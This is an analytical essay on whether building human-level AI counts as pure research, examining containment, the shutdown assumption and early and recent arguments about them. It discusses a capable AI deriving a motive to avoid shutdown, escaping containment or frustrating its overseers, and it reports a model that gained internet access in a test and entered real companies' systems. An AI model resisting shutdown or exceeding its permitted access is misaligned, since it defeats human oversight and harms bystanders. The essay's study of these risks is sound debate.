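# Is building thinking machines pure research? Containment, shutdown and the freedom to investigate

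## The argument and its terms

A thinking machine is a system with general intelligence at or above the human level. Researchers in Britain and the United States began trying to build one in the 1940s, and this has been the declared purpose of artificial intelligence (AI) as a field ever since. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, the computer scientist said that philosophers, psychologists and economists had also studied intelligent behaviour, but that AI was distinguished by its "explicitly constructive goal" of building intelligent machines.

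Whether they need anyone's permission is an old dispute. One answer treats the work as pure research, the kind scientists do to find something out and mostly do without asking outsiders. Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The work seeks knowledge.
2. Harm comes from the use of knowledge, not from study.
3. The system stays contained, so that nothing it does reaches beyond the laboratory.
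4. People can switch it off.
5. So the work should be as free as other pure research.

People more often assert one of these lines and take the others for granted. In 1964, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a version of the second to a reporter for *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in U.S. News & World Report. He said that a computer in irresponsible hands may be a dangerous weapon, but so may a knife, and "nobody would think of banning knives".

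### Which premises do the work

Only the last line is openly about values. The first is about what researchers want, and an outsider could check it against their budgets and what they do with the results. Premises 3 and 4 concern networks, software and people under pressure. Whether they are true depends on the particular system and laboratory, and can change within a few months.

Premise 2 is awkward because it sounds like a generalisation about where harm originates but is often used as a claim about blame. The magazine reported Fano as stressing that the computer itself is not at fault. That is surely right, but it settles very little, because people living below a reservoir want the dam inspected even though nobody would blame the reservoir for a flood. Fano seems to have agreed that safeguards were needed, since in the same interview he compared computing to an unstoppable river that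 people therefore had to control with dams and waterworks.

The argument is also missing a premise. Its four statements are all factual, so they cannot by themselves show that the research ought to be free. It needs a principle such as that people may investigate what they like, without outside permission, so long as they put nobody else at serious risk. Few people reject that principle, so most of the dispute is about facts. But experiments cannot settle how small a risk must be to count as no risk, or who may impose it on strangers who never agreed to it.

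In most subjects, studying a thing and using it are separate events, often decades apart and done by different people. A number theorist doesn't affect anyone by proving a theorem about primes. To study a thinking machine, though, researchers have to build it and run it, and a running system acts, if only by sending text to the person at the keyboard. Fano's knife stays in the drawer until someone picks it up. A running machine is comparable to the knife in the drawer only if its actions reach nothing outside (premise 3) or somebody ends them before they do serious harm (premise 4). Premise 2 still holds if either of these conditions is met perfectly. If neither is met, premise 2 is false of this subject, because studying the machine already involves using it.

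Perfection is a lot to ask of either, so the defence has to rest on the two together. Suppose, with invented figures, that containment fails in one project in a hundred and that people react too late to one breach in a hundred. Multiply, and one project in ten thousand ends in serious harm. But the sum is

P(serious harm) = P(breach) × P(late stop, given a breach),

and the second term applies only to cases where the first safeguard has already failed. Those are not average cases. A system capable enough to get past the barriers may be capable enough to frustrate the people trying to stop it, and nobody stops a breach that nobody has noticed. If the second term is one in two instead of one in a hundred, the answer becomes one in two hundred. Two safeguards that fail for the same reason are worth little more than one.

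### Two meanings of "pure"

Statisticians classify research by its purpose, following the *Frascati Manual*, the handbook of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for measuring research spending. Basic research is work to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view. Applied research is also work to gain new knowledge, but towards a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. The manual further divides basic research into "pure" research, which people do only to advance knowledge, and "oriented" research, which people fund because they expect it to help with some present or future problem.

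Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, thought that placing research on a single line from basic to applied misdescribed much of the best science. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he instead classified research by whether scientists were seeking fundamental understanding and whether they had a practical use in mind. Niels Bohr's work on the atom met only the first criterion, and Thomas Edison's on electric light only the second. Louis Pasteur's work met both, since he did fundamental microbiology while working on fermentation and disease. Stokes called such work use-inspired basic research.

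Research on thinking machines spans more than one of these categories. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote one of the first programs that learned from experience, distinguished two approaches, one aimed at a complete understanding of intellectual processes and the other at duplication. The first could be classed with Bohr's work, while the second is closer to Edison's. A laboratory that pursues both with the same machine is doing research like Pasteur's, which is probably the fairest description of most ambitious AI work.

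None of these terms describes how dangerous research is. The OECD's statisticians wanted to count money, Stokes wanted to change how governments fund science, and legislators have since drawn their own lines. The statistical and philosophical definitions classify research by the researcher's motive. In the argument over thinking machines, "pure" has also come to mean that the work has no effects outside the place where it is done, and to imply a right to proceed without permission. Research can easily be pure in one sense and not the other. A virologist may grow a dangerous pathogen out of curiosity alone, and a company may test shampoo labels for profit without endangering anyone.

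A declassified paper from the US National Security Agency, written around 1964, is a strong example of the first meaning. In the passage that Ptak (2011) quotes, the paper argues that if people can build a thinking machine then they must, as "a matter of self-respect", just as they had to climb Everest and visit the poles. It mentions no practical use for the machine. But the same list includes the flying machine, which someone had to make "no matter what the arguments against it", and which, unlike the ascent of Everest, spread far beyond the place where it was first achieved.

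Premise 1, if true, establishes purity of motive. The conclusion needs purity of effect, and only premises 3 and 4 can supply that.

### What "truly thinking" has to mean

People who speak of a machine that truly thinks sometimes mean a clever machine and sometimes a conscious one. Early writers mostly meant a clever machine, or declined to choose. When the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) mentioned the interest at the time in "thinking machines", he was referring to electronic digital computers. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), told U.S. News & World Report that computers could certainly learn to improve their performance. He said that whether to call that thinking was "a terminological matter".

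Russell gave the senators the definition the field adopted early: machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. He set sentience aside in a footnote, writing that AI researchers have little to say about it and that the problem is the machine's competence, as it is for a person losing to a better chess program.

That is the right way to take the word for premises 3 and 4, because a system with no inner life can still send a message out of the building. Consciousness matters to whether people should shut the machine down, and whether they would, but not to whether it can be contained. If the machine had experiences, switching it off might wrong it, and people who believed so might hesitate to do it.

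### Containment and shutdown

Containment means keeping a system from affecting anything outside a chosen environment. Shutdown means stopping it from acting further, by cutting the power, ending its process or refusing it computation. Either can happen without the other. A program on a computer with no network connection may stay contained for years while it keeps running. A program that trades shares on a public exchange isn't contained in any useful sense, but its owner may be able to shut it down at any moment.

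Containment and shutdown are separate, but shutdown depends partly on containment. To end a process, people must know where it is running, and if a copy has escaped, ending the original leaves the copy running. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. When the boy breaks the broom over his knee, each half goes on fetching water.

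Shutdown also does not undo what people have learned. Wiener called the computer "an irreversible piece of knowledge" in his 1964 interview. People could decide whether to use the machines, he said, but "the fact that they are there to be used cannot be turned off". A laboratory that builds a thinking machine and shuts it down after an afternoon has still shown everyone else that it can be done.

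Premise 4, as people usually put it, is also weaker than the argument requires. Almost any electrical machine can be switched off, but the argument needs the shutdown assumption, which is that people will be able to stop the system before it does serious harm. For that, somebody has to notice in time, understand what they are seeing and be willing to act.

### Four early statements

The idea of switching off thinking machines is almost as old as digital computers. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing mainly argued that one might reasonably describe digital computers as brains. He also considered machines that might think better than people do. He allowed that people could perhaps keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then the species would feel greatly humbled. He mentioned this method only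 in passing and did not argue that it would work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a gloomier prediction he made elsewhere that year, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control.

Wiener made the first sustained argument against relying on the off switch. He had earlier been less worried. In a line that introduces Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he located the danger in "what man makes of" the machine, which is nearly the wording of premise 2. He had changed his view by the time of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), partly because of a checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them, and their designers could no longer follow many of the steps behind the machine's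 moves. Wiener granted that the designers might in principle work out those steps, but perhaps long after the machine had finished its task.

Wiener argued that control depends on feedback. A person acts, sees the result and corrects. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he receives no information about where his limbs are. The operator may likewise have a switch that works perfectly but no way to tell when to use it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

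Wiener disputed the shutdown assumption in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. He had heard "again and again" that learning machines bring no new dangers "because we can turn them off when we feel like it". He answered that people need to know whether the danger point has come to turn a machine off effectively, and that having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know.

Wiener's argument is good but limited. It requires neither malice nor superhuman intelligence in the machine, only speed and irreversible effects. It loses most of its force where researchers can make the machine wait while they inspect each step, and can understand what they are inspecting. Wiener showed that being able to cut the power does not by itself justify the assumption, but he did not show that the assumption is false.

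Samuel had already replied to Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960. He was well placed to reply because Wiener cited his checkers program in *Cybernetics*. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, unless it malfunctions, puts out nothing that someone has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from these by rules the programmer specified. He held this view for the rest of his career. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified".

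Samuel's position was defensible on the record up to 1981, but it doesn't answer Wiener. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener's concern was whether people find out in time what the machine is doing. The owner of the bottle factory gave every instruction and still went bankrupt. Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded by allowing for "subsidiary intentions". Later theorists of instrumental convergence argue that avoiding shutdown is the sort of aim a capable system would derive from almost any other. Samuel's own 1981 comments give a reason to distrust this kind of reassurance, since he observed that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 partly because he wrongly believed that computers would always be severely limited.

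The last of the four statements came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known passage, found in a book extract on Bookmate, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control.

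It is strange to make survival depend on that proviso. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine, whereas Good expected to get the instructions for control from the machine after it was running. People would badly want a switch only if the machine weren't docile. Good's opening sentence is also hard to reconcile with premise 1, because he urgently wanted the machine for a purpose.

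Three positions have emerged from these exchanges. The first is that building a thinking machine is pure research, that its dangers are manageable inside the laboratory, and that those who do it should be as free as other scientists. The second is that it is not pure research, because building and running such a system affects other people's lives, whatever the researcher's motive. The third is that the work may go on, but only under conditions that someone other than the researcher can check. People who hold these positions disagree about where research ends and use begins, whether containment holds, whether a capable system would let itself be stopped, and whether the people in charge would use a working off switch in time.

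## The case for treating it as pure research

Almost nobody has defended all five steps of the argument in one place. The best version has to combine a chemist's writing about universities in 1962, a computer scientist's objections to a book in 1976, and the recent statements of several engineers and executives who mainly argued that people worry too much. They don't all want the same freedom, and some barely mention freedom.

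### Freedom of inquiry

The classic argument for leaving scientists alone comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he asks how a team could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers split the pieces and work separately, they make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in one person's share fit together. If a manager directs everyone, the team is only as effective as the manager. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next move.

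Polanyi thought science advances in the same way. Scientists read what others have published and choose the problems they are best placed to solve, and so coordinate with people they have never met, much as buyers and sellers coordinate through prices. Each scientist can also judge work in fields close to his own, and these overlapping judgements give all of science a common standard. Polanyi wanted scientists to have strong authority over one another, with no superior above them.

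Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945, somebody on a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He concluded that attempts to direct science towards the public good were bound to fail: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

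This is a strong argument against planners, but a safety rule that an experiment must not endanger the neighbours doesn't tell anyone what to discover. Polanyi's evidence is also rather thin. He relies heavily on one episode after the war, when committees of the Royal Society listed neglected subjects for British universities to take up and the universities seem to have ignored them. His relativity story also raises a problem for his case, because nobody can promise that a discovery's uses will be harmless if nobody can foresee them.

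Polanyi's argument is also difficult to apply to thinking machines because he explicitly set aside the large amount of science done in industrial and government laboratories. As the philosopher Márta Fehér explains, Polanyi thought of pure science as the search for truth for its own sake, unconcerned with social consequences, and of applied science as the search for useful knowledge. Companies now build most of the largest AI systems and keep much of what they learn to themselves, whereas the jigsaw method works only when researchers can see each other's results. A university group that studies small models and publishes its results has a good claim to Polanyi's protection, much stronger than that of a company training a secret model for sale. Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science also count against company laboratories. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*,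 thinks that these warnings deserve to be taken seriously, though Polanyi's main conclusions need a more moderate form.

### Understanding a mind by building one

In 1955 John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, and three colleagues proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. It was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The obvious way to test this is to try to build such a machine. A theory of how people plan a journey, for example, may look complete on paper until a programmer tries to run it and finds that steps are missing.

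Researchers have also learned a lot from failures. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could reliably clear a dinner table. Few people would have guessed from reflecting on their own minds that chess would be easier for a machine.

McCarthy defended this kind of work against Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who held that some AI projects were immoral whether or not they succeeded. McCarthy's fierce review of Weizenbaum's book was published as *An Unreasonable Book*. In a March draft, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum's view, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted Weizenbaum meant it literally. Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had misread the book's main points.

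One disagreement between Weizenbaum and McCarthy shows the value of building machines. Weizenbaum thought that computers could not understand humans because their experience would be too different. McCarthy (1976) replied in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that some people who cannot see, hear or speak still come to understand the world much as others do. Neither man could settle the matter by argument, but a machine that came to understand people, or persistently failed to, would provide evidence that philosophers have never had.

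McCarthy was more worried about who would get to decide. He thought the technology assessment movement, whose members wanted to judge the social effects of new technology in advance, was "wrongly attempting to get power of approval over scientific work". Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, so McCarthy asked for a definition and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty. In the published review he imagined a vague law on humane research, enforced by eager young lawyers, and a laboratory that needed more lawyers than scientists. He was right that people cannot obey a rule whose terms nobody will define, but this objection has little force against an instruction to keep a particular model off the internet.

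McCarthy was defending military work as well as curiosity. He wrote that he had included one passage in his draft "specifically to defend the Defense Department", because he thought the country suffered when scientists kept away from military work. The two positions are consistent, but the second makes him an odd person to cite in support of research with no application in mind.

The scientific argument also supports less than it may seem to. Someone who wants to know how children learn verbs can build a model that learns verbs and does nothing else. To justify building a thinking machine, a defender needs to name something that researchers can learn only by building a complete one. Such a thing may exist, since general intelligence may depend on the way many abilities work together. But success would not guarantee understanding. Engineers now train large neural networks by adjusting billions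 of numbers until the output improves. They can produce a fluent machine without knowing how it composes a sentence, and so achieve the duplication Samuel described without the complete understanding.

The defender can reply that a trained network is far easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every number inside it, change one, and rerun the same computation as often as they like. This is an advantage, though they have it with small networks too.

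### Leaving the use to society

On 2 November 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told his former colleagues there that scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works, and good to give mankind the power to control it according to mankind's own values. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, went further in *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947). He thought understanding nature was already hard enough, and that artificial limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter were unthinkable.

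This division of labour is attractive for democratic as well as scientific reasons. A physicist has no special competence to decide how a country should use its energy. If she suppresses a result because she dislikes its likely uses, she makes that decision for everyone else without having been elected to do so.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, argues that governments should regulate applications and leave research and development alone. The European Union's AI Act partly reflects this view by exempting systems built solely for scientific research. According to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, similarly distinguished research inside the laboratory from products outside it when he spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles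 on 14 September 2026. He said that developers can apply controls and safety evaluations before a system reaches users.

This only works if society has time to make up its mind after a discovery is made and before it is used. Oppenheimer's audience tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. Mankind at large had no say in it. A running AI system may leave no such time if it can affect the outside world while researchers are still studying it, so LeCun's line between research and application depends on containment.

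### Learning about the danger

Some defenders go further and argue that people who care about safety should want the machines built. In May 2024, LeCun objected to calls for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. He compared them to calling in 1925 for urgent work on controlling aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made a long-haul jet safe before the turbojet existed, and engineers later made jets safe through decades of careful refinement.

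Anthropic, an AI company that worries much more about AI risk than LeCun does, made a related argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The company thought that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that researchers would struggle to make progress on them without access to such systems. It also expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not it took part.

The argument depends on that last belief, because a thinking machine poses no danger until someone builds one. The need to study its dangers is a reason to build it only if others will build it anyway. Without that belief, the argument is like arguing for breeding a new disease to develop the cure.

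Still, theory cannot answer every question. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos used a good theory of nuclear reactions to calculate whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Nobody has a comparable theory of trained neural networks, so anyone who wants to know how often a given model will disobey an instruction has to run it and count.

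But this is also a reason for the experimenter to be modest. Someone who argues that people can't know the danger until they have built the machine can't use the same ignorance to show that the danger is small, and needs separate grounds for that claim. LeCun's analogy suggests one possibility, building weak systems first and fixing each generation before starting the next. Aviation developed in roughly this way, but not as pure research. The US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, a year after LeCun's imaginary conversation, and federal officials then began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

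### Why defenders think it is safe

LeCun has separate grounds, which he set out with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that people fear intelligent machines because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in human evolution, since clever primates could use their intelligence to rise in the group and leave more offspring. But intelligence is a means, like horns or claws, and doesn't supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection removed the ones that didn't. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct. Elsewhere LeCun has compared chimpanzees with orangutans, which are also clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another.

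He has also proposed a design that would give people control over a machine's drives. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest expected cost. In simplified form, the cost of a state *s* is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers set and the machine cannot change. TC comes from a part of the system that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Designers can include in IC a large penalty for hurting people. On this view, a machine would have a drive to survive only if someone wrote one in.

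The argument is persuasive about instincts but less so about reasons, because a machine with no fear of death could still work out that it cannot finish a job after someone has switched it off. In a 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell about a robot sent to fetch coffee, LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to stay on once the coffee had arrived, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. Philosophers still dispute what reasoning about shutdown would lead a capable machine to do, and David Thorstad is among those who doubt the more alarming answers.

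LeCun's optimism also concerns a machine he wants people to build. Laboratories mostly run large language models, which learn by predicting text and have no fixed list of drives for an engineer to inspect. Their training text comes from people, who did evolve by natural selection and have written at length about staying alive. A model could learn to imitate self-preservation without anyone intending it. LeCun has criticised language models for lacking the kind of control he proposes, so he can't cite his own design as a reason to worry less about them.

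The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relied more on ownership and physical infrastructure. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he described AI as mathematics and code on computers, "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He had a point, because a large model needs expensive chips and a steady supply of electricity, and it can't produce either itself. But owning the hardware doesn't guarantee control of it, since a company may own every chip in a building and not know what one program is doing on them.

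Huang based his case in September 2026 mainly on trial and correction. Just after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, Kiến Thức reported Huang's reply that people should not equate incidents that engineers can observe, reproduce and fix with speculation about the end of civilisation. He favoured test environments, independent evaluation and something like auditing. He told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can", but added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

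Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Testing cannot show that the risk is zero. If engineers run *n* independent trials without a disaster, they can usually be 95 per cent confident only that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. A thousand such trials would still allow a risk of about one in 330 per trial, and even this assumes that the next system resembles the last. To justify zero, Huang would need a theoretical reason why disaster cannot happen, perhaps one like LeCun's.

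Trial and correction works well when the errors are small and somebody notices them. Free Press Journal listed a recent case in which Google confirmed that its Gemini model had unexpectedly gained internet access during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of three real companies. Google said the model stopped each time it recognised the systems as real. Huang could fairly cite this as a fault that engineers had found and could fix, but nobody had asked the three companies to take part in the test.

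### Freedom, low risk and recklessness

Polanyi and McCarthy argued from freedom of research. They thought that outside direction would damage science, and some danger in the work would not have changed their minds. LeCun argues from both freedom and low risk. Huang's public case that month was about low risk and prosperity. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* pointed out that his company sells the chips. Someone who argues only from low risk should reconsider if a laboratory finds evidence of danger, and Huang allowed for this. In the same report, he suggested that laboratories could slow down or pause without waiting for the government if they found that they no longer controlled their work.

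None of them claims a right to hurt bystanders. When McCarthy asked whether it was immoral to try to write a program that would give psychiatric treatment, he added "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects". The US National Research Act of 1974 had required institutions seeking federal health funds for experiments on people to have a board review those experiments. By 1976, then, McCarthy was accepting precautions that included something very like the power of approval he opposed.

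Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists are not exempt from the duty everyone has not to be reckless or negligent. A reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk with others, and a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Douglas considers two grounds for an exemption. The first is that knowledge is valuable enough to outweigh everything else, but people already forbid some experiments on human beings no matter how much they would teach. The second is that somebody else could take over the duty of thinking about consequences. That person would have to follow the research closely and interfere in its decisions, so the scientists would lose the independence they wanted. Douglas concludes that scientists who want to keep their autonomy have to keep the responsibility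 as well.

The best reply accepts nearly all of this. Douglas holds scientists responsible for what they could reasonably foresee, so she doesn't blame Einstein for Hiroshima. A duty to avoid recklessness also doesn't automatically give outsiders a veto. LeCun can say that he isn't being reckless, because he has thought hard about the consequences and found the fears mistaken. He has met Douglas's standard if he is right about the risk.

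The reply works, but it gives up the claim that research should be free simply because it is research. The researcher's freedom now depends on an estimate of risk, and he may badly want that estimate to be low. Polanyi's answer was that scientists' areas of expertise overlap, so each can judge work close to his own. But they cannot judge the work of a laboratory that keeps its models and accidents secret.

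## The case that it is not pure research

Critics of the pure-research view argue that making a thinking machine is an act upon the world, even if the researchers are curious, careful and honest. The four main arguments for this depend on different claims, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### The experiment is the real thing

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, published "Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest" in 1976, during the American debate over recombinant DNA, the new technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. According to *A ciência pode tudo?* (de Oliveira and de Souza, 2021), Jonas put almost no limits on the search for truth, because knowing a truth harms nobody and leaves no less of it for anyone else. As long as science meant contemplation, scientists lived on what Jonas called a moral island, where their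 only duties were honesty and rigour. This changed when they began to experiment, because an experiment is always an action. They also came to rely on expensive instruments and on sponsors who expect something back. Jonas thought they were claiming a thinker's freedom for work that was no longer only thinking. De Oliveira and de Souza likewise write that scientists' complete freedom to think does not extend to their actions.

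In an earlier essay on human subjects, Jonas observed that physicists usually experiment on a small substitute for the thing they want to understand, whereas a doctor who experiments on a patient works on the original. A small program can stand in for a thinking machine, much as sand tipped down a board can stand in for an avalanche, but the complete machine isn't a substitute for anything. The file that researchers test may be the same one their company sells a few days later, with all the same capabilities.

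Jonas's argument needs more than the premise that experiments are actions, since boiling a kettle is an action too. In *Society as a laboratory*, the German sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) supply most of the rest. They trace scientists' exemption from the social consequences of their mistakes to seventeenth-century royal privileges, and argue that it holds only if laboratory work has practically no effect outside the laboratory. Researchers can ensure this by making their operations reversible or interruptible, or by keeping the effects too small to matter.

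That "or" makes the defender's task easier, because the defender needs only one of the three. The critic has to show that a thinking machine could have effects that are large, irreversible and not stopped in time. It's easy to show that some effects are irreversible, since nobody can make a stranger forget a secret. The other two points concern containment and the shutdown assumption, and a philosophical argument about experiments can't settle either.

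The best objection to Jonas is that his premise covers all experimental science. Krohn and Weyer concede that laboratory work always intrudes on reality as irreversibly as any other human activity, so they ask only that the damage be small. Jonas may also have been attacking a position that few people held. Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, observed that defenders of gene splicing rarely claimed an absolute freedom of inquiry. It was usually their opponents who brought it up, to refute it. Jonas's argument, like Douglas's, removes an exemption but does not show that any particular experiment is dangerous.

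### Projects that nobody should attempt

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists began to imagine automatic therapy. Their enthusiasm appalled him and was one of his reasons for writing *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In it he describes two kinds of project that people should avoid, or at least approach with great caution. He thought the mere idea of the first kind should disgust any civilised person. His examples included connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and replacing a person with a machine where the work calls for respect, understanding and love. The second kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, and meets no pressing need that people couldn't meet some other way.

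The worry about side effects is an argument about risk, but the objection to replacing people would stand even if the project worked perfectly. If a machine sentenced criminals more consistently than any judge, Weizenbaum would still have objected, because he thought such decisions require wisdom that comes from living a human life.

Weizenbaum's objection counts against research on thinking machines only if some projects are wrong whatever their results, and building such a machine is one of them. An example from Stich makes the first condition plausible. He imagines a scientist who wants to give preschool children massive doses of plutonium, which no discovery would excuse. But that experiment is wrong because it would hurt the children, and Weizenbaum needs a wrong that remains when nobody gets hurt. The second condition is harder to meet, because he objects mainly to giving computers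 certain jobs, and a laboratory could build a thinking machine without ever using it in a courtroom.

A defender of Weizenbaum might reply that a thinking machine could do all the jobs. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the top human level. He argues that this combination is what would allow companies to replace people wholesale. If he is right, replacing people is a large part of what investors are paying for, and Weizenbaum's objection applies to the project itself as well as to a few of its uses.

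Disgust is a poor guide, though. Many decent people were once revolted by the dissection of corpses, and later by heart transplants and test-tube babies, and most changed their minds. McCarthy's demand for a definition of the offence, which Weizenbaum never really met, is also still fair. Weizenbaum's argument may give a scientist a good reason to refuse the work, which is mainly what he asked for, but it gives a colleague who doesn't share his reaction no reason to stop.

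The biologist Robert Sinsheimer had a less personal reason for doubting free inquiry. In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, he admitted that for a scientist to challenge it was "akin to heresy". But he thought it had been easy to champion when people knew little and their technology was feeble, and that science had since given them great powers. His argument makes the dispute once more about the consequences of research and the people who would suffer them.

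### Risks that other people carry

Russell told senators in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to keep AGI systems safe, and that achieving AGI would therefore carry risks up to and including human extinction. Nearly everyone exposed to such a risk has had no say in it, unlike a test pilot, who agrees to the danger and bears most of it herself. Aguirre adds that even if the machines did as they were told, a few companies could absorb most economic activity, and governments might go to war to stop a rival from building AGI first. He thinks everyone should have a say in a decision this irreversible, and that companies and governments shouldn't settle it by default while racing each other.

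Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), treating disaster as the expected result rather than a risk to be weighed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, quotes the book's claim that building artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

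Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They share the book's pessimism but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. They point out that governments demand strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

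This argument holds only if the loss would be irreversible, the people exposed have a claim not to bear the risk without their consent, and the chance of loss is large enough to matter. The claim about consent can't be absolute, because every driver puts pedestrians at some slight risk without asking them. Nobody has asked the people who would benefit, either. Russell estimates that using AGI to raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living would be worth about 14 quadrillion dollars, and whoever stops the research also decides for the poor.

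A critic may answer that causing harm is worse than failing to help. Stich accepts this in many cases but thinks the distinction breaks down for research policy. If gene splicing would save many patients and kill a few, whether banning it harms the patients it would have saved depends on what would normally have happened. If scientists would normally have carried on, the ban harms those patients, and if they wouldn't have, it only fails to help them. Nobody can say which is normal for a wholly new kind of research. The critic has a stronger argument in irreversibility, because people denied a benefit this decade can still receive it in the next, unless they die before then.

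### How much depends on the probability

Suppose that a laboratory is deciding whether to run a new system. Every figure here is invented. If the work goes well, the system's discoveries save a million lives. There is a one in a hundred chance of an ordinary accident that kills 1,000 people, after which engineers repair the fault. There is also a chance *p* that the system causes a loss from which nobody recovers, killing all 8 billion people alive. Treating the million lives as certain, for simplicity, the sum is

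expected lives saved = 1,000,000 − (0.01 × 1,000) − (*p* × 8,000,000,000).

The ordinary accident takes off only ten lives. Almost everything depends on *p*.

| Chance of unrecoverable loss (*p*) | Expected deaths from it | Expected net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800,000,000 | about 799 million lives lost |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | about 7 million lives lost |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 200,000 lives saved |
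| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | about 992,000 lives saved |

The result changes sign when *p* is about one in 8,000. One adviser who puts *p* at one in 1,000 and another who puts it at one in 10,000 could both honestly tell the public that disaster is very unlikely, but by this calculation they should give opposite advice. Trials can hardly settle which of them is right. By the 3/*n* estimate applied earlier to Huang's zero, it would take about 24,000 trials without a disaster to show that the chance is below one in 8,000, and each trial could itself cause the disaster.

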